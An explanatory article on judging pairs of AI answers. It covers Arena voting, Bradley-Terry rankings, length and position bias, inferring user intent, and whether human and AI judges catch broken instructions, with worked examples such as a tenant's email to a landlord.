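# Judging two AI answers against what the user asked for: length, polish and other sources of error

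## What does it mean to compare two answers, and when is a judgment biased?

Pairwise comparison is a method for evaluating AI systems. A judge sees a request and two answers to it, then picks the better answer or, in some versions, declares a tie. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as those for advice, a cover letter or an explanation. Researchers pool many verdicts to rank AI models, and developers use them to train new ones. Arena, a public website where anyone can put a request to two models and vote, has collected more than 82 million votes.

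The results are only as reliable as the judging, and judges may reward an answer for its length or appearance. Deciding when that is a mistake takes care, because the extra length is often justified.

### From two answers to a verdict

Suppose a user in the middle of a recipe asks how many grams are in 8 ounces of butter, and wants the answer in one line. One model replies "About 227 grams." Another replies with a heading, the conversion formula, a small table for sticks and cups, and 227 in bold at the end. Both give the right number. Which answer is better?

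On Arena, the user who asks the question also judges the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which the site picks two models, hides their names, and shows their answers side by side. A user who can't decide may keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count toward the rankings. Chiang and colleagues asked users for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard.

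Some evidence suggests that comparing is also easier than grading. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate legal documents that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers favoured the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents one at a time against a rubric (a list of criteria), the higher-quality one scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring.

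Human judges like these are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI judge instead, a language model whose prompt contains the request, both answers and an instruction to choose between them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites. For each pair, the AI judge has to predict which website a real user preferred, and that user's vote counts as the correct answer.

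A reward model instead takes in the request and a single answer, and returns a number. Developers train it on past comparisons so that answers people preferred get higher numbers than answers they rejected. Comparing two answers then means scoring each separately and subtracting one score from the other.

Whoever the judge is, a comparison is usually recorded only as 1 for a win, 0 for a loss or ½ for a tie. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties made up roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in three Arena datasets. A tie may not mean that two models are equally good, since the closeness of the models' ratings had almost no bearing on how often users called one. The request mattered more, with ties 37% more likely on the easiest requests. If both models get the butter conversion right and the user calls a tie, we learn that the question was easy but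 very little about how the models compare.

These thin records are used both to rank models and to train them. Arena tells voters on its *How It Works* page that their votes shape public leaderboards and that developers receive some of the feedback to improve their models. Arena has also used 5 million pairwise votes to train image generators. A judge's errors can therefore distort a ranking and affect the behavior of models trained on those judgments.

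### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a given opponent or set of opponents. Suppose models A and B are compared 300 times. A wins 128, B wins 72, and 100 are ties. If we leave out the ties, A's win rate is 128 out of 200, or 64%. If we count each tie as half a win for each model, it is 178 out of 300, or about 59%. Both figures are correct, but readers can't compare a win rate with others unless they know how ties were counted.

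Win rates also depend on the opposition. Winning 64% against a weak model may be less impressive than winning 45% against a strong one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, deals with this by giving each AI model one strength score and assuming that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

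Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 0.576 gives 1 / (1 + 0.562), or 64%, which matches A's record against B without the ties. Leaderboards often rescale the scores so that a 400-point difference means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes for Arena's data. On that scale, a gap of 0.576 is 100 points.

In practice a computer fits all the scores at once. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure as a logistic regression: each comparison is a row of data that marks which model stood on the left, which stood on the right and who won, and the program finds the scores that best predict the winners. (Adding columns for differences in length and formatting gives style control, a way of adjusting the scores.)

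A single scale lets us compare models that have never been judged against each other. Suppose B beats a third model, C, 60% of the time, which is a gap of 0.405. Then A leads C by 0.981, and the formula predicts that A would win about 73% of comparisons with C. This works only to the extent that one number captures what a model is good at. If A is better at code and C is better at poetry, A's actual win rate against C depends on what people ask.

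It is also easy to read too much into a rank. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), people compared responses to marketing briefs, and the fitted scores implied that the top model would beat the bottom one in about 61% of comparisons. That gap between first and last place is smaller than the one between A and B above. A's 64% win rate also doesn't measure how much better its winning answers were, and they could have been only slightly better every time.

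### What a vote can express

Suppose the user votes for the long butter answer, perhaps just because they liked it and the table looked handy. That is different from judging that it met the request, which it didn't quite do because the user asked for one line. Correctness is a separate matter. If the short answer had said 237 grams, confusing ounces of weight with fluid ounces (8 fluid ounces is about 237 millilitres), it would have fit on one line but been wrong. Some answers can also be pleasant to read but unsafe to act on. A vote doesn't record which of these qualities the voter had in mind.

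Instructions to voters don't always make the standard for comparing answers clear either. On its *How It Works* page, Arena asks users to decide which answer "best fits your needs", but in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* it asks which response they "prefer". A careful voter could answer those two questions differently.

*Search Arena* (2025) estimated how citations affected users' votes on answers from models that can search the web. Citations that supported the claim next to them had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Users seem to have liked the presence of citations without checking what was in them. Voters in *SciArena* (2025), who judged answers about scientific literature, did prefer relevant and correctly attributed citations, so human judges don't always overlook citation quality. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026)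 found that even clinicians' preferences differed from their own scores for accuracy and harmlessness.

The sensible standard for evaluating an answer is the user's intent, meaning what the user wants from the answer, including what the request reasonably implies. Whether the user likes an answer is often good evidence of whether it meets that standard, but a user can like an answer that is wrong in a way they haven't noticed.

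### A test for bias

With that standard in place, we can define bias by a test. Take a pair of answers and a judge's verdict. Change only the length, formatting or position of an answer, while holding fixed how useful it is to this user, and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, it is biased. (One changed verdict might be chance, so evaluators run the test on many pairs and look for a consistent direction.)

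Position bias is easy to identify because swapping two answers doesn't change the text of either. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare each pair twice, once in each order. It keeps the preference if the two verdicts agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. Human voters can show position bias too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that votes from one of the site's modes favoured the answer on the left, and that Arena had added a term to its Bradley-Terry fit to account for the effect. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for data analysis, also controls for position.

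Length and formatting are harder to change in isolation because someone has to rewrite the answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model do this. In one of their examples, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word sentence about "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". Most of the added text is padding, but it also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which some users would find useful. Even this example, written to illustrate a change in length, also changes the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also collected three human votes per pair on a sample of the altered pairs, to see whether people found the altered version better.

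Reward models allow a finer version of the test because they produce scores. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and measures how much the gap between their scores changes. If the gap falls below zero, the verdict has flipped. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the same answer still wins, but most of its lead came from presentation.

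Under this definition, bias can favour the shorter text as well as the longer one. *Penalizing Length* (2025) studies automatic metrics that estimate translation quality. It defines length bias as the average score a metric gives to texts of a certain length, minus their true quality, and compares texts with the same true quality. The metrics tended to score longer translations too low.

The condition about usefulness matters most here, because padding makes an answer slower to use for the cook who asked for one line. If someone pads one answer and the judge switches to the short one, the judge is responding to the request, and we shouldn't count that as bias. A judge who switches to the padded answer has made a worse mistake than the test requires, because the padding made that answer less useful.

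### Why a correlation is not enough

Counting how often the longer answer wins is a common way to look for length bias, but it can't establish bias by itself, because answers that differ in length usually differ in other ways too, and sometimes the longer one is more complete. Li and colleagues note that on a reasoning question, writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. They therefore describe their own analysis of length and votes as observational.

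JudgmentBench is an extreme case, because the longer document was also the higher-quality one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Lawyers who judged only by length would have voted almost the same way as lawyers who judged only by quality. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. They kept each top-quality document and had the model regenerate the weaker one so that it was longer than the better one. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

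We can split this into two parts if we assume that length helped the better document before the reversal exactly as much as it hurt afterwards, and that nothing else changed:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length and the rest with everything else. This should make us less confident in the earlier finding that lawyers are good at picking the better document when they compare directly.

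Yang and colleagues don't call the 13.3 points length bias, and I think they are right. The regenerated documents may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the lawyers who switched had good reason to. The estimate is also rough, because the share of the advantage that remains after accounting for length could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%.

Other measures come closer to detecting bias but are still imperfect. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where the right answer is longer with its accuracy on pairs where the right answer is shorter. This is better than counting wins because it accounts for which answer deserved to win, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found the same pattern of lengths with opposite win rates, depending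 on the quality of the reasoning, a result that a judge rewarding only length would not produce.

Even comparing an answer with a rewritten version can mislead, because the rewrite may change more than intended. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores. A plain comparison of average scores suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the score. Comparing each review with a rewritten version gave the same false result, because the language model doing the rewriting also fixed the typos. They then had each rewrite rewritten again to restore the original kind of first letter, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both were free of typos, and the apparent effect of vowels almost vanished.

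When Reber and colleagues applied this method to real reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the plain comparison had implied. They suggest that length bias in reward scores may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same double rewriting on other models and still found a preference for the wordier answer in 60.1% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference. Together, these results suggest that raw correlations exaggerate length bias, but that some of it is real.

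## How can an evaluator tell what the user wanted?

Whether extra text is useful or padding depends on what the user needed, and a judge other than the user often has to infer that from a single sentence. Suppose a tenant types "Write a short email to my landlord about the broken boiler." One model writes four sentences that report the fault and ask when someone can come. Another writes three paragraphs that also mention the landlord's legal duty to provide heating and set a deadline for the repair. The first answer looks better because the tenant asked for a short email, but the second may be the one they need if they have already sent three polite emails and heard nothing.

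### The layers of a request

The tenant states that they want a short email to the landlord about the boiler. They only imply that it should ask for a repair, but an email that didn't would miss the point. Their purpose is to get the heating back and perhaps to have a written record in case the landlord does nothing. Almost any reader would also expect correct spelling, no invented dates, and text that is ready to send.

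An evaluator can be surer of some things the user wanted than of others. Anyone can check whether the answer is an email, and nearly everyone wants correct spelling. The purpose is much harder to know, and in this case the better answer depends on it.

An answer can follow the wording too literally or depart from it too freely. "The boiler is broken" is a short email about the boiler, but the landlord has to guess what the tenant expects. An email that adds a complaint about the rent departs too far from the request, even if the tenant would like lower rent. The three-paragraph version is harder to judge because its deadline serves a purpose the tenant may well have, but the tenant asked for a short email.

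### How AI developers define user intent

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, treated a user's intentions as including both explicit ones, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as getting a truthful answer. The October 2025 version of the company's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, asks them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording (OpenAI, 2025). Some requests contain no instruction, as when a user pastes an error message and hopes for an explanation. Others contain a slip, such as a missing "not".

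If the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask a question where that helps. It should assume the user has the goals of an average, reasonable person, so that it doesn't keep asking trivial questions. OpenAI also limits how freely a model may interpret a request. For example, a model can advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague but must not message the colleague without being asked.

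The better answer can depend on who is asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI counts a flat "no" as a violation, because the user may be a parent with a child listening. It prefers the model to say that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. An evaluator who checked only the facts would choose the flat "no", which would be the better answer for an adult testing the model's honesty.

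On length, OpenAI says models should be thorough, take on tedious work without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately, such as a complete email. But they should also avoid redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. Answers should be longer for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and shorter for chat and simple factual questions. A user who asks for the capital of France should get "Paris is the capital of France", with no preamble about the country's history and cuisine. But if the user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, OpenAI rejects a bare estimate of 100 because it lacks an explanation, and the user can't assess the number without knowing the assumptions behind it.

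Earlier messages also help an evaluator tell what the user wanted. If a model has just explained how to install a piece of software, OpenAI treats repeating the steps in the next answer as a violation. An evaluator who sees only the latest message can't spot the repetition and may reward it as thoroughness.

OpenAI classes most of this advice as guidelines, the weakest of its five levels of authority, so context alone can override it. The advice to give longer answers on complicated topics and shorter ones in chat ranks one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes describe changes on teenage users, false premises and older models, along with some small edits, but mention no change to the advice on intent or length.

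Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They use "helpfulness" to mean help that reflects care for people's deeper interests and intentions, not "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". An answer can therefore do exactly what the user typed, and please them, and still fall short. They also generally prefer judgment to fixed rules. For example, a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations would apply even when this wasn't in the person's interest. Similarly, an evaluator who always favoured the shorter answer, or always the more thorough one, would do so even when the other answer served the user better.

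### Giving judges the missing context

Researchers can test how much missing information matters by supplying it. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, started with 3,580 requests from five datasets used to evaluate models, most of them from Chatbot Arena. A language model classified 76% of the requests as open-ended and 19% as subjective. Another 18% lacked essential information, like "What is the best team in the league?", which names neither the league nor the sport. (A request could fall into more than one group.)

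Malaviya and colleagues then had language models invent context in the form of follow-up questions and answers. For the request "Is coffee good for you?", the follow-up might be "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes". Given that context, an answer that only praises coffee's antioxidants looks much worse. They kept the 1,881 requests that three models all labelled as needing context, with about nine follow-up questions per request. People who checked a sample found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

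Three pairs of AI models answered the requests. In the standard arrangement, neither the models nor the judges saw any context. In the second, only the judges saw it. In the third, the models saw it too and wrote new answers to fit it. Five AI models other than the two competitors judged each pair. Human judges evaluated the answers to 100 requests per pair in each arrangement, with three people judging each request. The table gives the percentage of requests each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model first. The rest were ties.

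| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Human | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Human | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Human | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

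Giving context only to the judges is the cleanest test, because the answers stay the same. In that test, the AI judges reversed their overall winner in all three pairs, although Claude's original lead over Llama was only 0.3 points. The human judges kept the same winner in every pair. When the models also saw the context, the human judges changed their winner in two pairs, but they were reading different answers, so those reversals partly reflect how well each model adapts to what it learns about a user.

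The human results also rest on few cases. The percentages for GPT-4o and Gemini correspond to counts of 40–33 in Gemini's favor without context and 48–30 in GPT-4o's favor when everyone had it. Gemini's 40–33 lead is too narrow to establish that it was ahead.

Malaviya and colleagues also found that judges agreed more when they had context. They measured agreement as the share of judges who voted with the majority on each request, averaged over requests. Among human judges, agreement was 66 to 71% without context and rose by about 3 to 9 percentage points with it, depending on the pair and the arrangement, but only the largest of the six increases was statistically significant. Among AI judges, agreement rose by about 3 to 11 points, and every increase was significant.

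Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. If three people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least two would always agree, and the measure would average 75%. If they chose at random among the two answers and a tie, it would average 63%. The human judges scored between 66 and 76% throughout, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance they did. The AI judges improved more clearly. Five judges tossing coins would average 69%, and with the original answers, context raised the AI judges' agreement from 64–73% to 75–81%.

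Human agreement was higher, at 77 to 83%, on requests where one answer met more of the follow-up requirements than the other. That makes sense, because judges can check such requirements one by one. But Malaviya and colleagues had the judges check them before choosing a winner, which may have changed some verdicts by drawing attention to details the judges would otherwise have ignored.

The same caution applies to the judges' written reasons. When judges had context, the share of reasons about style, length and other surface features fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, while reasons about relevance and correctness became more common. But people who have just filled in a checklist can easily think of reasons about content. Some of the follow-up questions were also about length and format, so a reason that sounds superficial may be a good one.

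A more serious limitation is that the context was invented. The person who originally asked about coffee may have had normal blood pressure. Context helps judges agree on which answer suits a particular imagined user, but they still can't know which answer suited the real one. All six models also date from 2024, so the win rates are weak evidence about current models, and newer AI judges may respond differently to missing context.

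Even without invented context, an answer can suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had an AI judge rate GPT-4o's default answers for different kinds of users. The answers appeared to fit people with basic knowledge better than experts, and people from Western cultures better than others, although human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the AI judge's. When told about the user, GPT-4o adapted especially unevenly to different preferences for length and detail. An evaluator who pictures a typical user should therefore be careful about who that user is, particularly when the two answers differ in length.

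### Why judges disagree

Judges who see the same request and the same answers often choose different winners. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged every pair of answers. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, with three to five people scoring each answer from 1 to 5, and the study treated the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

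The researchers then read samples of these pairs and labelled what seemed to cause the disagreement. A pair could get several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
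| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer covers factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. In an example of an underspecified task, the user writes "pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both readings are possible, although someone who knows databases would probably expect the command prompt.

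Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that developers are wrong to treat them as random noise. They are right that errors in the answers explain only a minority of the disagreements. But the other labels describe what the annotators disagreed about, which doesn't establish that both sides had good reasons. Some of those who chose the 356-word answer may have wanted help thinking about the gift. Others may have shown length bias, choosing it because its size impressed them.

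The annotators were also judging requests that came mostly from other people's conversations with AI systems. When they disagreed about the necklace, they may have been guessing differently about what one user wanted, rather than reflecting a difference between users.

Standard methods hide these splits. Developers often reduce several votes to the majority choice before training a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on combined scores from HelpSteer2. It scored its preferred answer higher by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and still by 1.22 when they diverged. The researchers also trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs on which annotators diverged from pairs on which they agreed, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect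 separation.

AI judges had a similar problem, consistently naming a winner where people disagreed. This can penalise a model that asks the user to clarify an unclear request.

### Do individual users rank models differently?

Voters on Arena don't have to guess what someone else wanted, because they wrote the request themselves. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from 2023 to test whether one ranking of models can serve everyone. They calculated a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the ranking based on everyone's votes.

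Gârbacea and colleagues compared each user's ranking of the models with the overall ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo, a rating method from chess that adjusts two players' scores after each game, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for choosing a model, because most users' preferences look so different from the overall ranking.

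That conclusion is too strong for so few votes per person. The average user had submitted 59 different requests, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared only about six times in one person's record. If a user prefers a model's answers 60% of the time in the long run, that model still has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer of six comparisons. A user with completely average taste could therefore easily end up with a personal ranking that looks nothing like the overall one.

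Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations differed from zero. But to show that tastes differ, we need to know how high the correlations would be if everyone had the same taste and cast only a few votes. A simulation could estimate this by generating the same number of votes per user from the overall ranking and recalculating the personal rankings.

The two methods gave different results from the same votes, which is another reason for caution. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is also unstable when data are scarce. If an AI model has won both of its comparisons with a user, raising its score always improves the fit, so there is no finite best score. A couple of lucky wins can therefore put an AI model at the top of that user's ranking.

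Some evidence suggests that the differences are not all noise. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a person's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their requests. Compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. However, they measured this on only 18 users and had chosen the network's design by its results on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

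Even a real difference in rankings may not reflect a difference in taste. A programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because one model is better at code and another at fiction, while both prefer short answers. The study doesn't separate differences in taste from differences in task, so it doesn't show how much users differ in the length they prefer.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

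If two judges disagree about the tenant's emails, their votes don't show why. They may have imagined different tenants, or agreed about the tenant and weighed brevity differently, or one of them may just have been impressed by the legal language.

To find out why two judges disagree, we can start by giving both of them the missing fact. If they learn that the tenant has already written three times and now agree on the longer email, the split came from missing information. If they still disagree, we can ask each of them which parts of the longer email help this tenant. A judge who points to the deadline has given a reason that others can assess, whereas "it sounds more professional" could describe almost any polished text. Asking for the same verdict again a week later is of limited use, because a judge can consistently prefer padding.

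When nobody can supply the missing fact, an evaluator can write down their assumptions about the request before looking at the answers. For the boiler, they might assume that this is the user's first email about the fault, that the user has a normal relationship with the landlord, and that the user wants a repair soon. Writing this down first makes it harder to invent a purpose that suits the more impressive answer. It also lets another evaluator disagree with an assumption without disputing the whole verdict.

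OpenAI does something similar when it tests models against the *Model Spec*. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 test conversations, each with a short note on what counts as compliance in that case. They found the notes made an AI judge's grading more accurate, although in principle the *Model Spec* should be enough by itself. To check a note, they wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked for cases where grading with the note gave a different result. A mismatch could mean that the note was wrong, that the AI judge had misread it, or that the human label was mistaken.

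One of their conversations also shows why evaluators need to see more than the user's message. A developer has set up a "HaikuBot" that must always reply with a single haiku, and the user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. An evaluator who saw only this request would favour an answer with three, but according to the note from Guo and Wolfe, only one is acceptable, because the developer's instruction takes priority over the user's.

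After choosing a winner under the assumed reading of the request, the evaluator should check whether the same answer wins under the other plausible readings. If it does, the assumption didn't matter. If the winner changes but one reading is much more likely than the rest, the evaluator can keep the verdict and record the assumption. If two readings are about equally likely and favour different answers, the evaluator should mark the pair as undecidable.

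In an undecidable pair, one answer may be much better for the user, but which one depends on something the evaluator doesn't know. This differs from a tie, where the answers are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues propose finding contested pairs and removing them from tests that use AI judges. That avoids rewarding arbitrary verdicts, but it also removes many of the unclear requests that could test whether a model asks a question when it should.

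It is safer to keep undecidable pairs and count them separately. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 25, and 30 are undecidable. Leaving out the undecidable pairs gives A a win rate of 64%. Depending on what those 30 users wanted, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, so B might be ahead.

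## How should correctness, constraints, format and length be weighed?

After deciding what the user wanted, an evaluator still has to compare two answers that usually differ in several ways. One may be more accurate while the other is shorter or easier to read. The tenant with the broken boiler asked only for "a short email", which gave little guidance on how to weigh such differences. Suppose another tenant is more specific and asks for a plain-text message to the landlord, under 60 words and without an apology, saying that the heating has been off since Monday and must be fixed by Friday.

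Answer A reads: "Hello, the heating has been off since Monday. It must be fixed by Friday. Please tell me when an engineer will come."

Answer B is 140 words long and has a bold heading. It opens with "I'm so sorry to bother you", says that the heating has been off since Monday, and adds that the tenant would be "so grateful" for a repair by Friday. A bulleted list then cites a law on landlords' repair duties and mentions that tenants can complain to the local council.

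B looks like the more careful piece of work. To find out whether it is the better answer, an evaluator can take six steps in order:

1. Restate the request in a sentence.
2. List its constraints, the requirements that an answer must meet.
3. Check each answer against every constraint.
4. Check the facts.
5. Ask what each extra passage does for this user.
6. Compare the presentation.

### Working through the example

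The tenant wants a message they can send now to get the heating fixed by Friday. B might have been the better answer if they had asked for a persuasive letter. The constraints come from the tenant's wording.

| Constraint | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the landlord | Yes | Yes |
| Plain text | Yes | No, it has bold text and bullet points |
| Under 60 words | Yes, 22 words | No, 140 words |
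| No apology | Yes | No |
| Says the heating has been off since Monday | Yes | Yes |
| Says it must be fixed by Friday | Yes | Partly, because it turns the deadline into a favour |

A does at least as well as B on every line and better on four of them, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much each constraint matters.

The next step is to check the facts. A repeats only what the tenant said, but B cites a law. That law may not exist, B may describe it wrongly, or it may not apply where the tenant lives. The tenant will send this message under their own name, so a false legal claim could embarrass them.

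To judge an extra passage, the evaluator can imagine deleting it and ask what the user would lose. Without the apology, B would be better. The legal passage might put pressure on the landlord, but the tenant didn't ask for it and had limited the length. A also has an extra sentence, asking when an engineer will come. It is worth keeping because it adds just eight words and helps the tenant arrange to be at home.

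A has already won before the evaluator considers presentation. B's headings would have counted only if the answers were still close, and in a plain-text message to the landlord, their formatting might show up as stray asterisks.

### When the request changes

Suppose the tenant instead writes, "My heating has been off since Monday and I want it fixed by Friday. Explain my options." This request has no word limit or ban on formatting, and B is now the better of the same two answers. A explains nothing. B is still addressed to the wrong person, but it would tell the tenant that the landlord may have a legal duty and that the council takes complaints. That information was padding under the original request and is now the most useful part of the answer.

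In practice, both models would write new answers. One answer might be "Write to your landlord with a deadline, then complain to the council." The other might give each option its own heading, with the likely cost, the time it takes and the risks. The second would probably win, because the tenant has to choose between the options and the headings make them easier to compare.

The longer answer would still be worse than the one-line answer if it told the tenant to stop paying rent and this could get them evicted where they live. Accuracy matters more for this request because the tenant is relying on the answer to decide what to do.

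### Do judges notice broken instructions?

An evaluator who skips all this and starts from an overall impression of which message is better may not notice that B broke the instructions.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this called LLMBar. It has 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 of them, the failing answer tends to be more appealing. For many of these, the researchers paired a weak model's answer to the real instruction with a better-written answer to a similar but different instruction. They then threw out pairs that a panel of ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right.

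Human experts agreed with each other on 95% of a sample of these difficult pairs. GPT-4, the strongest AI judge in the study, chose correctly 73.1% of the time when asked only for the better answer. Adding a few rules to the prompt, including one to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction", raised its accuracy to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote criteria for the specific instruction and its own answer before comparing the pair.

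Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often favored the more polished answer. These pairs were chosen to mislead, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. On 100 pairs adapted from existing datasets, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time even with the plain prompt.

Smaller failures, such as breaking a constraint, are easier to miss than an answer to the wrong question. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and AI judges on 160 requests that each included a precise constraint. Each request came with one answer that met the constraint and three that didn't. For example, one user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and a failing answer puts all its emoji at the end of the response.

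The top-ranked reward model found the right answer 66.3% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. On another part of the benchmark, where the wrong answers were off topic, the same model scored 98.4%. It could tell almost perfectly whether an answer was about the right thing, but it often missed whether the answer obeyed a rule about emoji. (Choosing from four answers is harder than choosing from two. A judge that got each pair right 87% of the time, independently, would find the best of four only 66% of the time.)

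Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that strong AI judges were nearing the maximum score on pairs from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. Their harder test, *IF-RewardBench*, published in March 2026, uses 842 instructions, some of which depend on earlier messages or on a developer's standing instructions. Judges rank about seven answers to each instruction. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.609 with the correct order, compared with 0.755 for human judges.

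Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of judging. In one, the judge decided whether each answer met each constraint, and the answer's score was the share it met. In the other, the judge compared whole answers in pairs. Checking constraints gave better rankings, scoring 0.572 against 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.238 against 0.054 for the weaker Llama 3.3 70B. This supports checking constraints before comparing answers. However, the judges who checked constraints received a list that people had corrected, while the others had to find the constraints in the request themselves, so some of the benefit may come from having a good list.

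Checking one criterion at a time also seems to help. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges either a single criterion or the whole list at once. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 82% with one criterion and 70% with the list, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Reasoning before judging improved accuracy by about 7 points in this study. This need not contradict LLMBar, because a judge that has to reason about whether a message contains an apology is less likely to be swayed by its headings. Checking criteria separately requires a call to the judge for each one.

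Scores also depend on which AI is the judge. Pan and colleagues had three AI judges grade the same model's answers against the full list of constraints at once, without reasoning. The share of constraints they considered met ranged from 55% to 80%. When the judges checked one constraint at a time and used reasoning, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

AI judges tend to be lenient even when they check item by item. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, had people label 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. Labelling every constraint as met would have been right 85.0% of the time. The best AI judge scored 85.8%, and eight of the eleven judge set-ups scored below 85.0%. The judges did catch some violations, which labelling everything as met would never do, but they labelled partly met constraints as met more often than as partly met. They might pass a near miss like B's "so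 grateful" for a repair by Friday.

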